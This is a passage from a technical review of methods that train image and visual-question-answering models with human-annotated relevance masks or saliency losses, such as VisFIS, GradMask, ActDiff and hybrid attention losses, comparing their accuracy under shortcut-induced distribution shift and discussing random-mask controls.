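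$$L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_r (1-F_r)\,|\hat S_r|, \qquad L_{\text{align}} = -\cos(S, E)$$

The sufficiency term trains the model to answer correctly from the relevant boxes alone. The uncertainty term discourages confident answers when those boxes are missing, and it measures the distance from a uniform distribution $U$ over all answers. The invariance term is an outside-region penalty on a saliency map scaled to unit length, and the alignment term rewards similarity between the map $S$ and the human scores $E$. Only the invariance and alignment terms use a saliency map.

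Ying and colleagues tested VisFIS on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks, GQA has photographs with boxes around the objects relevant to each question, and VQA-HAT has records of which parts of a blurred photograph people sharpened. They grouped questions by their opening words and split each group 80 to 20 between a familiar set and a shifted set, so that the two sets had different mixes of questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

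| Training | CLEVR-XAI, familiar | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, familiar | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT, familiar | VQA-HAT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 71.4 | 36.8 | 51.8 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 28.8 |
| No masks, random boxes hidden | 71.7 | 39.1 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 38.0 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 71.3 | 38.0 | 51.4 | 32.0 | 36.9 | 27.4 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 | 54.8 | 34.9 | 38.8 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random masks | 69.7 | 33.3 | 49.8 | 29.9 | 37.2 | 27.5 |

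VisFIS improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, so a model can use evidence better without losing accuracy on familiar data. With random masks, VisFIS did worse than ordinary training.

On the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions, VisFIS leads its random-mask version by 10.5 points, but this gap exaggerates the value of the human masks because random masks do harm here. If a fixed random mask hides the object that a question is about, the sufficiency term keeps training the model to answer without that object. A fairer comparison is with a model trained without human masks, with different random boxes hidden at each step. VisFIS still has a clear lead of 4.7 points over that model.

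Ying and colleagues also randomised the masks in one term at a time and kept the human masks in the other three.

| Term with random masks | Accuracy, CLEVR-XAI shifted |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| Sufficiency | 36.7% |
| Alignment | 39.6% |
| Uncertainty | 41.9% |
| Invariance | 44.2% |

The invariance term, which is the most similar to the 2017 penalty, worked just as well with random masks. It therefore apparently acted as a general regulariser, as Shrestha and colleagues had found for HINT and SCR. The alignment term depended on the human scores, and adding it alone to ordinary training raised accuracy by 4.8 points, more than any other single term. The sufficiency term lost the most when random masks were used, though part of that loss must come from the harm that fixed random masks do.

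Ying and colleagues also examined when a plausible saliency map, one that agrees with the human scores, accompanies a correct answer. They grouped four million predictions by how faithful their maps were, using tests that keep or remove the most salient boxes. Among predictions with highly faithful maps, about 90% were correct when the map agreed best with the human scores, compared with roughly 12.5% when it agreed least. For unfaithful maps, agreement was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

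This pattern might arise because easy questions produce both correct answers and well-placed maps, and Ying and colleagues say the trends are not necessarily causal. Across models, average agreement correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14). VisFIS agreed less with the human scores than the model trained without masks (a rank correlation of 0.23 against 0.29), even though it answered more questions correctly.

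Tests of whether a model uses the right evidence were not much help in choosing a model. Accuracy on familiar CLEVR-XAI questions correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted ones. Adding scores for sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance lowered the correlation to 0.852.

### Chest X-rays with misleading hospitals and camera angles

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, studied shortcuts in the images themselves. They began with artificial pictures of one or two crosses, with a box in a bottom corner that indicated the correct number of crosses in training and the wrong number in the test. An ordinary network ranked every test image the wrong way round. The methods that used masks corrected this to varying degrees, and networks with better saliency maps tended to give better answers.

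One control network didn't fit the pattern. It was trained only on pictures with shuffled background pixels, so it could not have learned what the box meant. It did well on the test, yet its saliency maps still highlighted the box.

The researchers then built two harder experiments from real X-rays. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one of two image collections, while in the test data, 90% came from the other. The relevant region was a large circle that excluded the edges of the image, where earlier networks had used the patients' shoulders. The second task was to detect pneumonia. The misleading clue was whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from the front or the back, and the relevant regions were boxes drawn by radiologists.

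All the networks were ResNet-18s. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores with respect to background pixels. ActDiff, which Viviano and colleagues introduced, penalises the distance between the network's internal features for the original image and those for a copy with a shuffled background. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the IoU calculated from integrated gradients. An area under the curve (AUC) below 0.5 means the network tends to rank healthy patients as sicker than sick ones.

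| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2017 penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Shuffled backgrounds only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff greatly improved the ranking of patients, but the IoU of its saliency maps fell from 0.05 to 0.02, so someone choosing a network by its maps would have rejected the best one. On the heart images, ActDiff and GradMask greatly improved the maps but raised the AUC by only 0.03 to 0.04, about as much as it varied between runs. Viviano and colleagues therefore doubt whether saliency maps can diagnose poor generalisation.

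GradMask's result for pneumonia resembles that of the guessing network in the bird example. The AUC rose from 0.20 to 0.49, so the camera angle no longer skewed the network's predictions much, but the network hadn't learned to recognise pneumonia in these images. The same network design reached 0.76 when training and test data contained no link between camera angle and disease.

The masks may also have been unsuited to these shortcuts. Two hospitals' images can differ in brightness or contrast everywhere, including inside the circle, and a penalty on the edges does not stop a model from using the differences inside it. Viviano and colleagues add that a pattern detector learned inside the relevant region can still respond to similar patterns outside it. They also caution that their datasets were small and the shifts severe.

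When the data contained no misleading link, some of the methods lowered the AUC. ActDiff reduced it from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart images and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. GradMask and the 2017 penalty stayed within 0.01 of ordinary training on both tasks.

### Accuracy gains from 2025

Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, combined human masks with a loss that needs no annotation. Their network produces one map per disease from its attention weights. The human part of the loss compares each map with radiologists' marks, using a version of the Dice score. The other part penalises similarity between the maps of different diseases:

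$$L_{\text{DAL}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(A_i, A_j)\big|$$

where $A_i$ is the map for disease $i$ and $K$ is the number of diseases. Shu and colleagues trained on the ChestX-Det collection, which has 3,025 training and 553 test images, to detect four conditions. The scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| KAD, the network they started from | 88.1 | not given |
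| GAIN, adapted to a transformer | 88.0 | 67.8 |
| Human masks only | 88.4 | 66.9 |
| Separate maps only, no human masks | 89.3 | 67.6 |
| Both | 89.3 | 69.4 |

Adding human masks to the annotation-free part did not improve the AUC. F1 was 1.8 points higher with both parts, but it varied by 1.9 points between runs. Shu and colleagues also added random noise to the test images, and the curves with and without human masks were almost identical. They used the dataset's own test split and did not remove any shortcut, so the experiment measures general accuracy and resistance to noise but not whether the network stopped using a misleading clue.

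Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, did remove a shortcut at test time. Their method alternates between two steps and never computes a saliency map:

1. An ordinary update trains the whole network on the labels.
2. The program blanks out everything outside the marked region and passes both versions of the picture through the convolutional layers. It then trains one extra layer to make the features of the full picture resemble those of the blanked one.

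The separate steps are meant to stop the two losses from pulling the same weights in opposite directions.

They tested the method on simple drawings of foxes and cats, which differ only in the shape of the head, and on photographs of two similar bird species, where the beak was marked as relevant. In some runs, they added to the training pictures squares whose position or colour revealed the class. The test pictures never had squares. Accuracy is in per cent.

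| Training data | Labels only | 2017 penalty | Tao and Shokri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drawings, no squares | 83.7 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| 1,000 drawings, squares added | 60.1 | 60.5 | 72.8 |
| 60 bird photographs, no squares | 68.4 | 74.9 | 86.0 |
| 60 bird photographs, squares added | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.8 |

On the drawings, the squares lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 23.6 points and the new method's by 17.5, so the method reduced the loss, but most of it remained. On the birds, the squares didn't lower the accuracy of even the network trained on labels alone, so the 18-point gain there comes from learning better from a tiny dataset, not from avoiding a shortcut.

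Another of their tests gives better evidence that the networks learned the marked feature. They removed the bodies from the test drawings, leaving only the heads, a triangle for a fox or a circle for a cat. After training on 100 balanced drawings, the new method classified 81.3% of these correctly, compared with 62.3% for labels only and 60.6% for the 2017 penalty. But they did no run with random marks, so part of the gain could still come from the extra layer or from training on blanked pictures.

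When data are scarce, adding region annotations can give higher accuracy for less money than labelling more images. At Tao and Shokri's prices of 1.2 cents per label and 3.6 cents per box, 100 drawings with both labels and region annotations would cost $4.80 and gave 79.9% accuracy, while 500 drawings with labels alone would cost $6.00 and gave 75.4%.

### Changing the training data instead

Tao and Shokri argue that anyone who knows about a shortcut should simply remove it from the data. Some results support this. When Rieger and colleagues left out the skin photographs that contained coloured patches, they got almost the same result as with their explanation loss. On the heart X-rays, shuffling the background gave the highest average AUC of all the methods, although its results varied a lot between runs.

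But an altered picture may no longer look like the pictures the network will classify. When camera angle and disease were unrelated, training on shuffled backgrounds lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Accuracy also depends on what replaces the hidden content. When Ying and colleagues combined the sufficiency and alignment terms, filling the hidden boxes with a constant of −1 gave 70.7% accuracy on validation questions, while shuffling the boxes' contents gave 46.1%. An explanation loss on a saliency map needs no replacement because the network trains on the original picture.

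Rebalancing groups requires examples that break the shortcut, but not masks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several remedies when such examples were very rare. On the harder set of artificial squares, Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues used to minimise the loss on the worst group, raised average accuracy across groups from 51.1% to 61.3%. DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data, reached 52.1%. RR-ClArC, which penalises the network's sensitivity to the shortcut in its internal features, reached 79.6%. CFKD, which needs no group labels and adds altered copies of images to the training set, reached 94.5%.

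Group DRO looks weaker here than it did on Waterbirds, partly because the validation sets had only two images from each minority group, which makes choosing the best network almost random. If every training image follows the shortcut, as in Waterbirds-100, there is no minority group to give more weight, and the remaining options are masks or altered images.

Training can also combine clean data with saliency maps and drop the prediction loss. A teacher network first learns from pictures whose backgrounds contain only noise. A student network then trains on the original pictures solely by matching the teacher's saliency maps. In a 2024 test with COCO objects pasted onto scenes, the scene revealed the object's class in every training picture. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

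| Training | Familiar scenes | New scenes | Misleading scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.4 | 20.6 | 9.8 |
| 2017 penalty | 29.1 | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| Student copies the teacher's answers | 84.7 | 60.7 | 52.4 |
| Student copies the teacher's saliency maps | 73.6 | 71.0 | 69.2 |

The student trained on maps hardly used the scenes. Copying the teacher's answers alone brought 43 of the 59 points gained on misleading scenes, so most of the benefit may come from a teacher that never had access to the backgrounds. The maps still made a substantial difference, but the attribution method was critical. The maps in the table came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. With Grad-CAM maps, accuracy on misleading scenes was only 23.8%. In later tests on Waterbirds and on X-rays from hospitals absent from training, the approach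 again performed better than the competing methods.

### Designs that isolate the effect of the masks

A random-mask control can show whether human annotations improve accuracy only if the random masks do not themselves reduce it. In HINT they did not, and the comparison showed directly that the human scores contributed almost nothing to accuracy. In VisFIS they did, so the comparison needed a second control with similar regularisation but no masks. The loss that pushes all answers to zero and the random hiding of boxes both provide such a control. Each control also needs its own search for $\lambda$, because a weight chosen for human masks may be too strong for random ones and make the control look worse than it should.

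Opposite masks on the same pictures are an even stricter test, because general regularisation can't push the same network in two opposite directions. On Waterbirds-100, masks on the bird pushed Rao and colleagues' B-cos network in the opposite direction from masks on the background.

The test images matter as much as the masks, since a random split of the original data still contains the shortcuts, and adding noise does not remove them. To measure reliance on a shortcut, researchers can change only the shortcut in each test image, for example by putting the same gull on water and on land, and count how often the model's prediction changes. They should also report accuracy on both versions, since a model that always predicts "waterbird" would never change its prediction. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, because a method that makes a model use the right regions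 should not need a large drop in training accuracy to do well on the test.
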